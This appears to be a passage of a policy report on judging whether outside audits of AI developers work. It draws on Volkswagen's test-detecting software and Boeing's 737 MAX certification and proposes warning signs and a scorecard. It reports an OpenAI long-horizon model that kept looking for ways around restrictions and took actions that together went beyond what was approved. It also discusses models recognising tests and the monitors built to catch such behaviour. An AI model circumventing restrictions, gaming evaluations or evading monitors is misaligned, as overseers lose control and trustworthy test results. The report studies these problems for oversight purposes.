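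It is much worse at distinguishing true disclosures from attractive ones. The institute says that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Two of the 37 indicators directly measure whether outsiders have reviewed the developer's evaluations or tested the model before release. With equal weights, these two would make up about 6% of the overall grade. Five others give credit for taking part in voluntary schemes: reporting to the G7, signing the EU Code, signing the Seoul commitments, answering the institute's survey, and endorsing a statement against developing superintelligence for now. Some of these, such as the EU Code, impose real duties, but answering a survey demands far less of a developer than letting an auditor in.

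A company could also improve its grade through transparency alone. Raising its mark for information sharing from C to A would add a third of a point to its overall score, about the difference between a C and a C+. Publishing more is useful, but the higher grade would not mean that anyone had confirmed what the company published. One expert on the panel warned of "safety-washing", in which companies advertise their products as safer than rivals' although the products differ only marginally in the largest risks.

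The experts found that almost no company had arranged a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that payments from developers limited the independence of some outside testing. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, and it reported that those tests finished after staff had already been using the model widely for some time.

There is little sign that the ranking has changed what companies do. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one improved, four fell and three stayed the same. While the index was grading them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, and Anthropic kept first place. xAI, which had taken part in earlier surveys, didn't answer this one.

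Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is the index's most plausible success. But the index notes that Meta and others were updating their safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the law may explain the improvement. The falling grades don't prove that the index failed either, because the institute added a panel member and two indicators, and companies might have behaved even worse without an index. Without a comparable group of unranked companies, nobody can tell from the grades whether the index changed companies' behavior.

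Restaurant hygiene grades changed kitchens because diners saw them when deciding where to eat. An AI ranking would have a similar effect only if buyers used it to choose a model, for example if a hospital group refused any product below a certain grade. Companies would then also be more tempted to raise their grades through polished reporting. To prepare for this, the institute could publish two scores for each company, one based on everything it reports and one based only on what an outsider has checked. Buyers could base their requirements on the second.

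## Judging whether the oversight works

A legislature that has set up audits has to find out whether they make AI models safer or only give developers a better report to publish. Official approval can't show which. American regulators approved Volkswagen's diesel cars and Boeing's 737 MAX, and learned of serious problems with both only after they were in use.

### Volkswagen and the predictable test

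To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that the car meets emission limits in five standard tests. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats some of these tests in its own laboratory. The car drives on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds that lasts 1,874 seconds in the main test.

Volkswagen installed software in its cars that detected emissions tests. The software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It turned the emission controls fully on during a test and reduced them in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold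 about 590,000 cars with such software, from model years 2009 to 2016.

The EPA's repeat tests could not expose this because they were the same tests. Spot checks like those in Gujarat would have missed it too, since they catch falsely reported measurements, and the cars really did pass.

Outsiders found the discrepancy by testing cars on the road as well as in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to run these tests on three European diesels. The resulting 2014 study led the EPA and California's air regulator, CARB, to investigate. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, Volkswagen admitted what it had done when the regulators demanded an explanation in September 2015.

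The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) gives the agency's reasons for missing the fraud. Diesels were a tiny share of cars, Volkswagen had not disclosed the software as the law required, and the EPA relied on its standard tests. Outside experts agreed that there had been no clear red flag. They had also assumed that penalties and reputational damage would deter cheating. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, but a company that saw a 2% chance of getting caught would have put its expected penalty at only $86 million.

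The EPA did have some warning. Volkswagen had failed to disclose two similar devices in 1973 models, and the agency had later brought cases against General Motors, Ford and Honda.

Unpredictable tests would have exposed the fraud sooner. In 2015 the EPA began to vary its test schedules and to measure exhaust on the road with portable equipment. By January 2017 these methods had helped it accuse another manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, of using an illegal device.

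An AI evaluator can do the same by rewording a test, hiding it in an ordinary work session or building it from real tasks, then reporting how much the score differs from the one on the standard test. A large difference does not prove that the developer cheated. The EPA accepts that such devices sometimes result from bad design, and a model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

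### Boeing and delegated approval

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check parts of a new aircraft on its behalf. Boeing still pays these authorized representatives. The FAA approved the first 737 MAX on March 8, 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, on October 29, 2018 and March 10, 2019, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor although the aircraft had two, and most pilots did not know that the software existed. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, traces how much Boeing and its representatives knew:

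- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew of this evidence, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed.
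- In 2015, a representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. Boeing kept the design.
- In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign until after the first crash.

Other official reviews support the main point. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA had misunderstood MCAS, and the process did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. AIN (2020) reported that Boeing submitted its formal safety assessments of MCAS more than four years into a five-year process, and that FAA managers said this was not unusual. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of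 regulators, wrote in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that complying with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety". The panel also found that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system, according to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019).

These findings don't show that delegation always fails. The panel credited the FAA's certification process with a major part in an excellent safety record, including only one passenger death on U.S. airlines in more than ten years. It took no position on delegation in general, but wanted better communication about what the FAA was approving.

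The problem came to light only after two crashes, but two rules could have exposed it earlier. The first would require delegated staff to report safety concerns directly to the FAA. The House committee noted that in some cases the representatives had broken no rule by staying silent. The second would require a new safety assessment whenever a company makes a safety-related function more powerful.

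When the FAA approved the repaired aircraft in November 2020, it made the compliance decisions on the design changes itself, HSToday reported. Although the FAA had taken this work back, the Senate Commerce Committee found that during this second approval Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

A regulator that relies on an AI developer's own tests is in a similar position to the FAA. It can require the staff who ran the tests to report any concerns directly to the regulator, and require the developer to report each new tool or permission it gives the model after the assessment.

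### Warning signs in the audit record

Reviewers can spot some problems by comparing many audits, even if each one looks sound. One sign is a cluster of results just inside a threshold, as in Gujarat. Suppose a regulator collects the ten results closest to a threshold. If honest results are equally likely to fall on either side, nine or more of the ten will land on the safe side only about 1% of the time.

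A cluster of results just inside the limit can have an innocent cause, because a developer may keep improving a safeguard until it passes and then stop. The regulator should rerun the tests to check. Most of the new results will also pass if the developer really improved the safeguard, but more will fail if someone adjusted the figures.

A long run of clean audits is also suspicious. If one audit in ten should find a serious problem, the chance of 20 clean audits in a row is 12%, and the chance of 40 is about 1.5%. Nobody knows the right rate for AI, and outside auditing is too new to have a long record, so this warning sign is based more on arithmetic than on past cases. The regulator can estimate the rate by having a second party repeat audits.

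An adverse finding doesn't have to mean that a model is dangerous. METR criticized the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 report but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low. A regulator should count such findings and record what happens to them, because an agency can have honest experts and still ignore them. FAA managers, for example, overruled their own experts on lightning protection for the Boeing 787.

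An audit's conclusions can also become outdated when the product changes. The FAA officials who approved the change to the pilots' manual were thinking of an older, weaker version of MCAS. A July 2026 audit of Claude Fable 5's biology filters would have been out of date in August, when Anthropic removed most of the blocks. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. They would examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, review a developer again after a new release or serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts by computer. A reviewer can check for outdated findings by comparing the version named in the audit with the one customers are currently using.

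The last sign is a public summary that is milder than the private report, as with Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. A reviewer with access to both versions can pick 20 claims at random and mark whether each is milder, harsher or unchanged in the public one. Any summary leaves out details, but if those details are nearly always doubts, the company is probably omitting them to make a better impression.

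### Incidents that the tests missed

All these signs come from documents that developers and auditors write. Incidents provide a separate check because they show what a model did outside of tests.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI first gave it to a limited number of staff and monitored its use. It behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but added up to something OpenAI would not have approved.

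OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately, then restored limited access. The company reports that improving the model's results on the new tests also made the model behave more safely in real use, which is good evidence that the tests reflect real behavior. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. But it gave no figures, and its statement that it has seen no serious evasion since depends on its own monitoring.

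A governance body can use each serious incident to grade the audit that came before it. If the auditor had reported a weakness in the area where the incident occurred, that counts in the auditor's favor. If the auditor had cleared the area or never looked at it, someone should find out why.

The number of reported incidents is hard to interpret, because it falls both when models get safer and when companies report less. A method that ecologists use to count fish can help estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose a developer reports 20 incidents, outsiders independently learn of 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The developer reported half of the incidents that outsiders found. This suggests that it reports about half of all incidents, so the true total is about 40. The two lists together contain 25, which leaves about 15 that are on neither list. The estimate will be too low if both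 groups tend to notice the same conspicuous incidents, which is likely.

### What insiders can reveal

Employees often know about a problem long before an incident. Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in 2016, at the height of work on the 737 MAX. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure got the survey from a whistleblower. If the FAA had run such a survey itself, it could have acted on the answers before it approved the aircraft.

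California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports.

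The law leaves out employees in other jobs who see something dangerous, and it doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists among those staff can report to. The European Union's whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, is broader and also protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why the list of protected recipients matters. On October 9, 2026, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. According to OpenAI, an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

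The researchers rejected this account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

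Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared or which rules they broke. Both could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that was too strict for the work OpenAI had given them. A company needs to protect its secrets, and an evaluator can lose them to hackers. But staff who can lose their jobs over a conversation with an evaluator will say less, and the evaluator may never notice what is missing.

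SB 53 might not settle a case like Korbak's, since it does not name METR as a recipient and he described the conversations as ordinary work. A legislature could add approved evaluators to the list and require developers to put in writing what staff may tell evaluators. It could also have a regulator review any dismissal of safety staff that involves contact with an evaluator. The regulator could see the confidential evidence and publish only its conclusion, which would protect honest employers and employees.

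### Protecting outside researchers

The researchers in West Virginia didn't need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars. AI researchers usually test a model through an account that the developer can close, under terms that may forbid attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. They may also fear a lawsuit or prosecution under anti-hacking laws.

In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. It also concerns security flaws, so it may not cover testing whether a model deceives its users.

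The protection that Brundage and colleagues recommend for good-faith research would help fill these gaps if it covered account suspensions as well as lawsuits. A legislature could protect researchers who avoid other people's data, report a flaw to the developer privately and allow a fixed time, such as 90 days, for a fix before they publish. Researchers should not need the developer's approval, because the developer could then refuse its critics.

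Developers can fairly object that criminals would pose as researchers. An independent body could register projects in advance, and developers could keep monitoring the accounts and report abuse to that body. The protection should not cover collecting instructions for weapons of mass destruction, because the legislature can leave that work to government testers.

Even with these rights, outsiders would mostly see the product with its safeguards on, so their work adds to official testing and doesn't replace it.

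### A scorecard after two years

The EPA Office of Inspector General found in 2018 that the agency's compliance division still had no comprehensive measures of whether its program for cars was succeeding. A legislature can avoid this by writing measures into the law at the start. The legislature's audit office should apply them, so that the regulator doesn't evaluate its own work.

The limits below are starting points, and a legislature should adjust them to the number of audits. The scorecard is better at detecting failure than proving success. Volkswagen's cheating began with model year 2009 and lasted until 2015, so a two-year review could have missed it.

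| Measure | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Tests under changed conditions | Nobody ran one on a claim that decided a release, or a changed test reversed such a claim and the model stayed on sale without new safeguards |
| Results near a threshold | Nine of the ten closest results are on the safe side, and repeat tests don't confirm them |
| Adverse findings | None in 40 audits, or officials overruled one without giving written reasons |
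| Age of findings | A developer relies on an audit of an earlier version, and nobody has checked what changed |
| Public and private versions | In a random sample of 20 claims, the public version of any claim omits a doubt that could change a release decision |
| Serious incidents | More than half were in areas that auditors had cleared or ignored, or a developer hid one it knew about |
| Anonymous survey of safety staff | More than 20% report pressure or fear of speaking to evaluators, or fewer than half reply |
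| Outside researchers | A developer punished someone who followed the rules, and the regulator did not act within 30 days |
| Effect on developers | No audit led a developer to change a model, a safeguard or a public claim |

If the system fails the last measure, the legislature should check the record of adverse findings. If auditors found problems and nothing changed, the regulator needs stronger powers or more willingness to use them. If auditors found nothing, the legislature should first have a second party repeat some of their work, because the developers may have been careful or the auditors may have missed problems.
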